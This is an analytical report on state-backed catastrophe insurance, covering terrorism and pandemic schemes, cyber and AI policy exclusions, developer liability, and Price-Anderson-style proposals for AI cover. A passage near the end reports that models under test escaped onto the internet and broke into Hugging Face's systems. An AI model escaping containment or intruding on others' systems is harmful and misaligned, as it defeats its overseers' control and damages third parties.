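Some government backstops cover more than the kind of disaster that prompted them. Britain added nuclear, chemical and cyber attacks to its terrorism scheme before suffering a catastrophe from each. Spain's public insurer, the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, dates from 1954 and covers natural disasters as well as terrorism. Britain's pandemic guarantees for films and live events were narrower and covered only COVID-19.

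### Borrowing after the loss

David Moss of Harvard Business School regards managing risk as a basic function of government, like taxation or regulation. In *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government* (2008), Moss points out that governments already shift risk through bankruptcy law and spread it through public pensions. The main economic argument for adding catastrophe reinsurance to that list has four steps:

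1. An insurer needs capital for a correlated loss before the loss happens.
2. Holding that capital is expensive, so cover costs far more than the expected loss.
3. A government can borrow when the loss occurs and recover the money over many years.
4. A government can therefore provide the cover more cheaply.

Moss adds that any private company can fail, which matters when a promise may not fall due for decades.

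Governments are partly responsible for the cost of capital. *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (Jaffee and Russell, 1996) studies public schemes in California, Florida and Hawaii, and argues that private insurers would probably return if they received the same tax, accounting and regulatory advantages. But regulation doesn't fully explain the shortages of coverage. As an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes, reinsurers are largely unregulated, yet some of the worst shortages began when they refused to sell.

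The best objection to state cover is that capital markets are large enough to absorb the losses. In their later paper, Jaffee and Russell put the insured loss from the 2001 attacks at $35.6 billion in 2005 dollars, about the average annual growth in American property and casualty insurers' surplus over the next four years. Insured losses from natural disasters in 2005 were almost three times as large. New capital also arrived quickly after the attacks. Nine new insurers had set up in Bermuda by March 2002, eight months before Congress passed the Act. Gron and Sykes therefore argue in *Terrorism and Insurance Markets* that federal cover tends to come too late to help with a short-term disruption. This is a fair criticism of creating a scheme after an attack, but an existing scheme can respond to the next one.

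The industry's total capital is a poor guide to what insurers can pay, because each company owes only its own claims. Cummins cites research from the late 1990s estimating that American insurers could have paid more than 90% of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe, but that about 140 of them would have failed.

Catastrophe bonds reach a wider group of investors. They had raised only about $10 billion in total by March 2005, though the market has grown since. In late 2004 they paid investors about three and a half times the expected loss. That was half the 2001 multiple, which suggests that some of the early cost came from investors' unfamiliarity with the bonds.

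Investors accept catastrophe risk partly because a hurricane does not normally move the stock market. A pandemic does, so they would lose money on it just as their other investments fell. The objection is therefore persuasive for an attack like the one in 2001 but much weaker for a pandemic.

Jaffee and Russell also argue that many firms hardly need the insurance, because investors who own shares in hundreds of companies already spread the loss of any one building. This applies to large listed companies, but a restaurant owner usually has most of their wealth in the restaurant.

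State borrowing has a cost as well. The Congressional Budget Office told the Senate in 2005 that the risk costs about the same whoever carries it, and that a federal programme moves it from shareholders and property owners to taxpayers. Jaffee and Russell would have the state act only as a lender of last resort, making temporary loans to insurers at a market rate. The state would then have to judge whether an insurer could repay, which is easier than judging how likely an attack is. A loan would not save an insurer that owed more than it could ever earn back, or help a firm whose policy excluded the loss.

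### Whether insurers overcharge for ambiguity

A second argument is that insurers charge too much when experts disagree about how likely a loss is, and that a government could charge less. Hogarth and Kunreuther thought such ambiguity had helped bring governments into flood insurance and nuclear liability.

The evidence includes a survey of underwriters that Kunreuther and colleagues reported in 1993. The researchers sent questionnaires to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and received 171 replies from 43 of them. Each underwriter priced an unnamed peril, and either earthquake damage to a factory or liability for a leaking underground tank. In the main comparison the best estimate was a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The researchers varied whether experts agreed on the probability, and whether the loss was certain to be $1 million or could be anything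 from nothing to $2 million. The underwriters' answers imply these average premiums:

| | Both known | Only probability disputed | Only size uncertain | Probability disputed and size uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril (24 replies) | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake (23 replies) | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking tank (32 replies) | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

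Underwriters charged 50% to 84% more when both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain. Even when neither was uncertain, they charged well over the expected loss, although they had been told to leave out expenses and profit. They may have been considering the risk to their company's whole portfolio.

Part of the extra charge may be an unintended result of how companies set prices. An actuary may raise the estimate to allow for ambiguity before passing it to an underwriter, who raises it again without knowing the actuary already has. If each adds 25% to an expected loss of $10,000, the price becomes $15,625.

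Kunreuther and colleagues also wrote to 1,390 reinsurance and specialist underwriters, but only 123 sent usable replies, so the researchers held interviews as well. The reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. They tended to refuse cover at any price if they thought they lacked an important fact.

These surveys support the claim that insurers dislike ambiguity, but they are not evidence that the state would price the risk better. Uncertainty that all customers share is dangerous to an insurer, so charging for it may be prudent. American states, for example, set up funds that covered tank owners at an estimated 10% of the commercial price. Insurers may have been overcharging, but the Environmental Protection Agency thought that at least a quarter of the tanks were leaking, so the states may have been charging far too little. Inspecting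 a tank cost about $1,000 and would have removed much of the uncertainty.

Jaffee and Russell object that an insurer can charge extra when the probability of a loss is uncertain and still sell the cover. A Swiss Re executive told the Senate that the company mostly avoided insuring terrorism because it could not quantify the frequency or severity of attacks. Yet in January 2005 a Swiss Re subsidiary sold investors bonds covering California earthquakes, whose probability is also very uncertain.

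A government has the advantage that it can compel payment of surcharges after a loss, so it doesn't need to know the probability beforehand. Members of a mutual insurer could also agree to pay afterwards, but some might fail or refuse to.

### Governments that control part of the danger

Some supporters of state cover argue that governments should bear losses they help to cause. Cummins describes how this argument applies to terrorism. Foreign policy affects who wants to attack a country, and policing affects whether they succeed. Insurers control neither, and much of the information they would need to predict an attack is secret. If the party that controls a risk should bear its cost, the state should pay at least part of the loss.

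Cummins's premises about control and secrecy are sound, but the conclusion also depends on governments responding to costs as firms would. A factory owner who pays for fire damage has a reason to install sprinklers. Ministers who mishandle security do not personally pay the insurance bill, and they have much stronger reasons to prevent an attack than its effect on a reinsurance fund.

Jaffee and Russell doubt that a government would let secret intelligence influence premiums, since a sudden price rise for one district could reveal a suspected plot. They also point out that better information would justify state insurance of all terrorism losses, not just reinsurance of the largest.

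The argument is stronger for pandemics, because governments ordered the closures that caused much of the lost income. Making governments pay might discourage unnecessary closures, but also necessary ones. Also, under the American proposals, state governors would have ordered most closures and the federal government would have paid.

### Relief that will come anyway

The last argument starts from what governments do after a disaster, whatever they said before it:

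1. A government will help the victims of a large catastrophe.
2. Firms expect this help, so they buy less insurance and take less care.
3. If the government sells cover in advance, it can collect premiums and set conditions.
4. Once cover is available, the government will give less unplanned relief.

Moss illustrates how much public expectations have changed in the United States. In 1887 President Cleveland vetoed drought relief for Texas because "the Government should not support the people". After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush signed a $10.5 billion aid package and called it a down payment. The relief programmes of 2020 are further evidence for the first premise.

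The evidence that people rely on such help is weaker. Moss once claimed that people rely on federal aid when they build in dangerous places, but now calls the evidence mixed at best and notes Kunreuther's observation that residents of these places do not seem to expect it.

The final premise is the most doubtful. The Cato Institute's *Rethinking Disaster Policy* warns that public insurance may increase taxpayers' costs because disaster aid continues alongside it. American farm policy once provided both. *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss* (Priest 1996) reports that a farmer who lost a crop worth $100,000 could receive $42,250 in disaster aid with crop insurance and $39,000 without it, so declining insurance reduced the aid by only $3,250.

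The terrorism schemes could have the same problem. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) distinguishes what the law obliges the government to pay from what people may expect it to pay. After a large attack, Congress might help uninsured firms or cover losses above the $100 billion cap, and the Treasury might decide not to collect all the surcharges it could. Selling cover in advance therefore saves public money only if politicians later refuse aid to some of the people who did not buy it.

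### Subsidy and lost incentives

George Priest, a law professor at Yale, rejects the idea that governments are natural insurers of catastrophes. In his account, insurers not only compensate people for losses but also reduce risk, by pooling independent losses, charging risky customers more, and leaving part of each loss with the customer. A government cannot make correlated losses independent, and it is under political pressure to charge everyone the same and pay generously. It can move money to the victims, but Priest considers that redistribution rather than insurance.

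Priest's examples come mostly from two government reviews of farm aid. One Missouri farmer received $200,000 after the 1993 floods for property bought three weeks earlier for $138,000. Three counties received 45% of the national aid for lost turnip greens, though none had reported planting any before the programme began. Committees that included local farmers set the expected yields, so recipients' neighbours often decided their payments.

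These cases are better evidence about direct relief than about reinsurance. Under Pool Re and the American Act, private insurers check claims and pay part of them, so they have a reason to detect fraud. The Paycheck Protection Program, which did not measure firms' losses, is closer to these cases. Priest also says little about borrowing, which is the state's main advantage when losses are correlated.

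Priest's criticism of subsidised prices applies more directly to the American Act. Jaffee and Russell cite a 2005 Insurance Services Office estimate that federal support was worth 30% of the terrorism premium in the highest-risk areas, including New York City and Washington. The estimate was 5% for five other large urban counties and zero elsewhere. The subsidy therefore went mainly to owners who had chosen the most dangerous places. Congress has since reduced it by raising insurers' share. Priest also argues that expected relief can make insurers less careful, because a company that may fail in an earthquake has less reason to insist on strong buildings if the state will pay its customers.

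Moss replies that critics have predicted moral hazard whenever the American government has taken on a new risk. In 1830 an opponent of limited liability in Massachusetts warned that shareholders would become reckless, and critics said the same of bankers when Congress created deposit insurance in 1933. Moss thinks both policies mostly worked because lenders watched the companies they lent to and federal supervisors watched the banks. When the government loosened supervision of savings and loan associations in the 1980s while insuring more of their deposits, many of them took wild risks.

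Moss would require insurers to cover disasters, including terrorism, but let them pass up to 80% of the risk to a federal reinsurer, along with the same share of the premium. An insurer that charged $10,000 could pass on $8,000 and 80% of any claims. Because it would keep a fifth of the risk, it would lose money by charging too little, so the government would not have to set a price. The insurer would still bear only 20 cents of each dollar lost, as it does above its deductible under the present Act, but the government would receive a premium.

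Priest and Moss disagree more about principle than about design. Priest would prefer to end disaster aid altogether. If that is politically impossible, Priest wants the state to charge risk-based premiums and use deductibles and exclusions, which is close to what Moss proposes.

### Choices in designing a scheme

Existing terrorism schemes have answered the main questions of design in different ways. The details for France, Germany and Spain come from Cummins and describe 2005:

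| | How the state collects money | Limit on public support | Must firms buy cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In advance, from premiums and surplus | None | No |
| United States | Surcharges after an attack | $100bn of insured losses a year | No |
| France | Premium in advance | None, above €2bn of private cover | Yes, with property insurance |
| Germany | Premium in advance | €8bn, above €2bn of private cover | No |
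| Spain | Premium in advance | None | Yes, with property insurance |

A premium encourages care only if it varies with risk. If everyone pays the same rate, the owner of a vulnerable building saves nothing by strengthening it. A surcharge on all customers after a disaster has the same fault. A government that does not know the right price could auction a limited amount of cover, an option in The Hamilton Project's *Financing Losses from Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Bids would show what buyers thought the cover was worth, though buyers would offer less if they expected free relief.

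A cap on government coverage leaves the largest losses with firms, which gives them some reason to avoid dangerous concentrations of property, but only if they believe the government will keep to the cap. Unlimited coverage gives customers more certainty but leaves them and their insurers no financial reason to worry about the worst case.

When cover is voluntary, customers may decline it because their risk is low or because they underestimate it. California's public earthquake insurer charged prices close to expected losses, yet the share of the state's eligible homeowners with earthquake cover fell from 33% in 1996 to 13.6% in 2003. Making cover compulsory solves this, but safe firms then subsidise dangerous ones unless prices vary with risk.

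Jaffee and Russell favour an end date for subsidies, because private companies have little reason to develop alternatives to a permanent subsidy. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act has always had an end date, but Congress has extended it four times, so insurers can reasonably expect another extension.

A finance ministry that must pay after certifying an attack has a reason to refuse or delay certification. A governor whose closure order triggers federal payments has a reason to issue one. An independent body would have less reason to favor either outcome when deciding whether an event qualifies, but policyholders would still need a deadline for its decision and somewhere to appeal, as they have in Britain.

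## Cyber and AI exclusions written before a catastrophe

American insurers excluded terrorism only after the attacks of 2001, which caused $59 billion in insured losses. Neither cyberattacks nor artificial intelligence has yet caused an insured loss close to that size, but many cyber policies already exclude the largest attacks, and American insurers have had standard forms for excluding AI since January 2026.

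### One fault, thousands of claims

A flaw in a widely used software product or cloud service can produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once, whereas businesses far apart are unlikely to burn down on the same day. Three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate the market for rented cloud computing, according to the *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Reinsurers have the same problem because insurers in other countries cover users of the same products.

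A software fault can cause widespread failures without an attacker. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Attacks can also spread far beyond their targets. The American Academy of Actuaries' *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026) recounts how the NotPetya malware began in Ukraine in June 2017 and reached companies across Europe, Asia and the Americas.

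AI may make such events more likely. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that attackers took more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018, but only about 10 hours in 2026. The figures appear in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Companies that use the same software now have far less time to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it at all of them.

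### War and infrastructure exclusions

The American and British governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military, and some insurers cited war exclusions in their property policies to refuse claims, including one for about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and CSIS reports that the case settled in January 2024, the day before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear it.

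In July 2019 Lloyd's told its members to state, starting in January 2020, whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. Since March 2023 it has also required specialist cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An insurer can still pay a hospital if a foreign intelligence service destroys its records, but it would probably refuse if the same attack disabled hospitals and banks across the country.

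Many cyber policies also exclude infrastructure failure, meaning the loss of services the customer does not control, such as the electricity grid or the main networks of the internet. A factory with such a policy can claim for income lost when hackers shut down its own computers, but may have no claim for an equal loss when they shut down the region's power supply.

These exclusions followed a costly event, but one much smaller than the attacks of 2001, just as American insurers excluded viruses after SARS, which was not a pandemic. They remove coverage for the losses most likely to hit every customer at once. FDD accepts that insurers need some exclusion for war but wants it limited to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary. It also points out that no settled case law defines cyber war. An insurer relying on the exclusion may have to prove who was behind an attack,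 which can take months or be impossible.

### The case for a federal cyber reinsurer

In May 2026 FDD asked the Treasury to recommend a separate federal reinsurer for cyber losses. The reinsurer would divide losses much as the terrorism Act does, with a retention, a shared layer above it, a cap and surcharges afterwards. Insurers would also have to share anonymised claims data.

The main difference from the terrorism Act is the trigger. The government would start paying once the industry's total cyber losses passed a set amount, so no official would have to certify an attack or identify the attacker. Losses from a defective update could qualify as easily as losses from a foreign hack.

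Extending the terrorism Act would be harder, because most cyberattacks are not terrorism. The American Academy of Actuaries suggests that the Act should at least have a separate standard for cyberattacks that doesn't depend on who carried them out. The Academy also notes that technology companies often buy cyber cover as part of a professional liability policy, which the Act excludes. The firms whose failure would affect the most customers may therefore have no federal protection.

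FDD argues that a shortage of affordable cover is already visible. By official estimates, malicious cyber activity cost the American economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, while domestic insurers paid about $3 billion in claims in 2023. Those claims equal only 3% to 5% of the 2016 cost, but the gap is weak evidence of a shortage of reinsurance, because many firms have never bought cyber insurance and some that did have decided it was poor value.

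The price of reinsurance is better evidence, and it has been falling. The American Academy of Actuaries reports that cover for losses above a retention was 32% cheaper in January 2026 than a year earlier, after adjusting for risk. Reinsurers were offering more cover than insurers wanted to buy. Investors also bought cyber catastrophe bonds from Beazley and Chubb in December 2025 and a bond covering cloud outages from Hannover Re in March 2026.

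American cyber premiums fell 7% in 2024, but the number of policies barely changed. The drop looks more like falling prices than insurers leaving the market, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent need for public money.

Reinsurers are competing to sell cyber cover, but this does not show what would happen after a catastrophe. Insurers have already excluded the worst attacks from that cover, and reinsurers have not yet paid for a cyber event on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Terrorism reinsurance was also easy to buy in America until September 2001. The argument for acting now is that Congress could design a scheme calmly and have it ready.

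FDD's proposal would still leave the largest gap open, because it would reinsure only the risks that insurers cover today. It suggests that the government could deal with acts of cyber war by selling insurance directly or paying for relief afterwards. A state-backed attack that disabled the country's banks might cause enormous losses but lead to very few payments from the new reinsurer.

### Britain's narrower protection

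Pool Re covers cyberattacks only if they are acts of terrorism and cause physical damage. A power station's owner could claim if terrorists hacked it and made a turbine explode, but 10,000 companies could not claim if terrorists wiped their records, because no property would be damaged. The OBR noted in 2022 that the wider danger from cyberattacks includes lost revenue and harm to intangible assets, neither of which the scheme covers without physical damage.

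Covering those losses would be a much bigger commitment. The OBR warned that an unlimited guarantee for them could be harder for the government to afford than the one for terrorism, partly because a new scheme would start without a fund like Pool Re's.

Without a scheme, ministers decide what to do after an attack. When hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so the company could keep paying its suppliers. The guarantee protected jobs quickly, but the company had paid no premium for it, and smaller firms could not count on the same treatment.

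### What the AI exclusions remove

Until recently, most American business policies did not mention AI, so they gave firms silent cover for losses involving it. General liability insurance, for example, pays when a firm injures someone, damages their property or defames them, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the virus exclusion of 2006, published three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, computer code or other content. Insurers have been able to use them since 1 January 2026:

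- The broadest removes all three kinds of general liability claim if they arise from generative AI.
- A narrower version removes only defamation and similar claims, including some over advertising.
- Another applies to separate policies that cover a firm's products and completed work.

If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured the customer, the narrow form would leave the shop's cover in place, but the broadest would remove it.

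Some insurers have written their own, wider exclusions. W. R. Berkley's applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that contain it. CSIS objects that an injured person's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the lawsuit. Lawyers usually want an insurer available to pay, so they would have a reason to leave AI out. But a victim harmed by AI might be unable to describe the accident without triggering the exclusion.

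More than 60 insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, have applied to use AI exclusions, most of them with the standard forms. State regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests by April 2026, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Approval allows an insurer to add the exclusion but doesn't require it, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many policies exclude AI. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to add one.

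Nobody has published a national count of policies that contain these exclusions, because each state receives only its own filings. Regulators have said little about how broad the exclusions should be. The state regulators' association adopted a bulletin on AI in 2023, but it concerns insurers' use of AI, not the cover they sell to other firms.

A table by the Geneva Association makes insurers' retreat from AI risks look larger than it is. It compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the count includes combinations that would not be covered even without AI, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. A firm needs only one policy to cover each risk. In October 2025, when the table appeared, firms could still insure against bodily injury, property damage, privacy breaches and discrimination in hiring under at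 least one kind of policy.

The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or changing software without a person approving each step. That month the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated with other firms and researchers that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them. AIUC benefits if customers think their existing policies are unreliable, but if the estimate is roughly right, the new exclusions could remove most of the cover that firms now have for agents.

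### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. For example, if Munich Re and a lender agreed that a mortgage-screening tool should make mistakes in no more than 2% of cases, the policy would pay when the error rate exceeded 2%. The insurer can test such a tool before setting a price.

Armilla covers inaccurate output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines. AXA XL has covered some AI risks since 2024, but only for companies that build or run their own generative models. A small firm that uses ChatGPT cannot buy that protection, even though it is less able to inspect the model.

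The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk, where insurers first excluded digital losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. This is a good reason to expect that firms will be able to insure routine AI mistakes.

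The cyber market is a less reassuring precedent for catastrophes. It took about 20 years to mature, and its policies still exclude the largest attacks. CSIS is more worried about insurers retreating from coverage. Its study was funded by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed inspectors of AI systems, but its evidence that coverage limits are low is still hard to dismiss. AIUC's highest limit is a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright case.

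### Many customers, one model

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that produced "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Firms in unrelated industries often use the same few models, so a flaw in one model could cause losses across those industries.

Even a remote chance of a flaw that affects every user at once has a large effect. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. Nine-tenths of that chance comes from unrelated mistakes and one-tenth from a shared flaw, so the flaw appears about once in 1,000 years. When claims are rare, the correlation between two firms' claims roughly equals the share of their risk that comes from the common cause, which here is 0.1.

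In the earlier example, a correlation one-tenth of this made the typical error in the average loss as large as the expected loss. Here the typical error is about three times the expected loss. In 999 years out of 1,000, about 90 firms claim, for a total of $9 million. In the remaining year all 10,000 claim, for a total of $1 billion. An insurer could satisfy the European rule on capital without preparing for that year at all, because it comes less often than once in 200 years.

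Nobody knows whether the chance of a shared defect is one in 1,000 or one in 20. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) consider the lack of historical data the main obstacle to insuring AI. As with terrorism, years without a catastrophe would provide little of the missing data.

Low limits only partly reduce the danger. An insurer that sold 200 policies with $50 million limits to users of one model could still owe $10 billion. To control its total exposure, it would have to know which model each customer used, but the Lloyd's Market Association found in 2025 that insurers collected little information of this kind.

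Companies that use the same model won't necessarily suffer losses together. A model that invents a legal case for one firm may answer the next firm's question correctly, and a defect in medical advice won't harm a company that uses the model to write advertisements. Users may also notice a problem and stop using the model before everyone is affected. CSIS argues that AI losses would be more correlated than cyber losses, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure each disrupted many companies at once, which suggests that the difference is smaller than CSIS claims.

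### Who would pay for an AI catastrophe now

Developers' contracts leave most losses with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms. Suppose a hospital group pays $2 million a year for a model, and the model's mistakes injure patients who win $100 million from the group. The group could recover at most $2 million from the developer. With a $50 million AI policy, it would still have to pay the remaining $48 million itself.

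Several developers make an exception for intellectual property and promise to pay claims against their customers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities. These promises help a publisher accused of copying, but the usual ones would not help the hospital.

The patients never agreed to the contract, so its cap would not stop them from suing the developer. They would have to show that the developer was legally responsible, which may be difficult. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence, even though there is little agreement on what a careful developer would do.

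If they won, the developer's insurance would probably cover only a small part of a catastrophic loss. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is required before it can sell shares to the public. The filing warns that the company's policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It adds that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

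Companies list many remote dangers in these documents, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is. But cover is scarce. Kalinich has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for the leading developers, and Sellers notes that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's copyright settlement, which was far smaller than a catastrophic loss.

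OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, but any risk that a captive does not reinsure stays with its owner.

The developer's own assets would therefore matter most. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to the reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is more than twice the insured loss from the attacks of 11 September 2001. However, the company has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It does not owe all of that today and expects to pay much of it from future revenue, but a catastrophe could reduce that revenue just as victims were claiming damages.

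A company that cannot pay the damages it might owe is called judgment-proof. Liability deters it less because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Anthropic could pay for a very large accident, but a small developer with a capable model might be unable to pay the damages from its first serious lawsuit. Its victims would then bear whatever their own insurance did not cover.

Some victims will have had no dealings with the developer. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering such an event. It asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for the wider community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study.

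## Proposals for public cover of catastrophic AI liability

OpenAI could probably afford what Hugging Face asked for, but proposals for public AI cover are mainly about accidents that would cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $60 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion accident, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion, but it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $300 million, because they can lose no more than the company. If the measure costs $500 million, the owners would lose money by adopting it, even though society would gain overall.

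*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that competition makes this judgment-proof problem worse, since a developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. Companies are unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily because, as *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) points out, they have little reason to insure against damages they could never pay.

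The problem matters most where a government relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how it shares responsibility with the customer who instructed the model.

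### The nuclear model

Many of the proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act makes reactor owners responsible for harm to the public, and they must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, it limits what they owe to the money available from two layers of private cover. The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors:

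| Layer | Who pays | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance for each site | Private insurers | $500m |
| Charges after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158m for each | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge of 5% on those charges | The same owners | $0.75bn |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each reactor in the country, even if they had done nothing wrong. Owners therefore have a financial reason to care how their competitors run their plants. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the maximum charge would take almost seven years, and some victims might have to wait.

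For large reactors, the Price-Anderson Act sets out a procedure for approving payments above the liability cap but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, does not say where the money would come from. Supporters of AI schemes often describe the government as the third layer of cover, which overstates what Congress has promised for these reactors. The guarantee is firmer for reactors below 100 megawatts, because the government pays for damage above their required insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

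No American accident has used up the first layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics consider the cap a subsidy because damage could exceed it, while supporters value the guaranteed source of compensation up to that amount.

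### Charging developers for the harm they might cause

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, who now works for AIUC, proposes adapting the nuclear rules to AI. The developer of a leading model would be liable for a catastrophe even if it had not been negligent. Victims could sue only the developer, its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. The rules would also apply to events that could easily have become catastrophes.

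A second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposes that the government indemnify developers for losses too large for insurers, meaning that it would pay the damages they owed. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and surveyed experts would estimate the probabilities. If the experts put the chance of a $200 billion disaster at 0.1%, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $200 million.

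The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but would pay less if the risk looked small. To encourage honesty, Trout uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In simplified form,

Score = log₂(actual share of experts giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

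For example:

| Chance of disaster | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 65% | 50% | −0.38 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Above 1% | 15% | 30% | +1.00 |

People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the chance is above 1% will therefore expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and so to earn the best score. This makes telling the truth the best strategy, as long as the expert believes most of the others are telling the truth too.

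Developers could still gain more from a lower fee than from a good score. Trout suggests making the bonus very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second remedy might encourage developers to exaggerate the risk so that their rivals pay more. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would fine anyone who colluded.

A more basic limitation is that the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy. Its scores do not depend on whether disasters happen, so experts who share the same mistake can all score well. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

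Trout would spend the fees on AI safety research that developers chose to support. The government would match developers' contributions so that each project received the square of the sum of their square roots. It would add nothing to a single contribution of $9 million, but if nine developers gave $1 million each, it would pay $72 million, bringing the total to $81 million. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry. But because the fees would be spent on research, the government would have to borrow to compensate victims after a disaster.

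### Pools and shared debts

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance for leading developers, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme losses. In the first draft, from April 2025, the pool covers "recurring, non-catastrophic losses", whereas Price-Anderson's shared layer covers accidents too large for one site's insurance. Ordinary insurers can already handle many small, recurring losses, so this pool would do less than Price-Anderson's to fill the gap in cover. A law review article, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also takes Price-Anderson as its model but focuses more on ordinary uses of AI, such as medical tools and self-driving vehicles.

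Friedman would instead require leading developers to cover the shortfall if one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated riskiness, based on factors such as computing power and revenue. American states similarly require insurers to help pay the claims of a competitor that fails.

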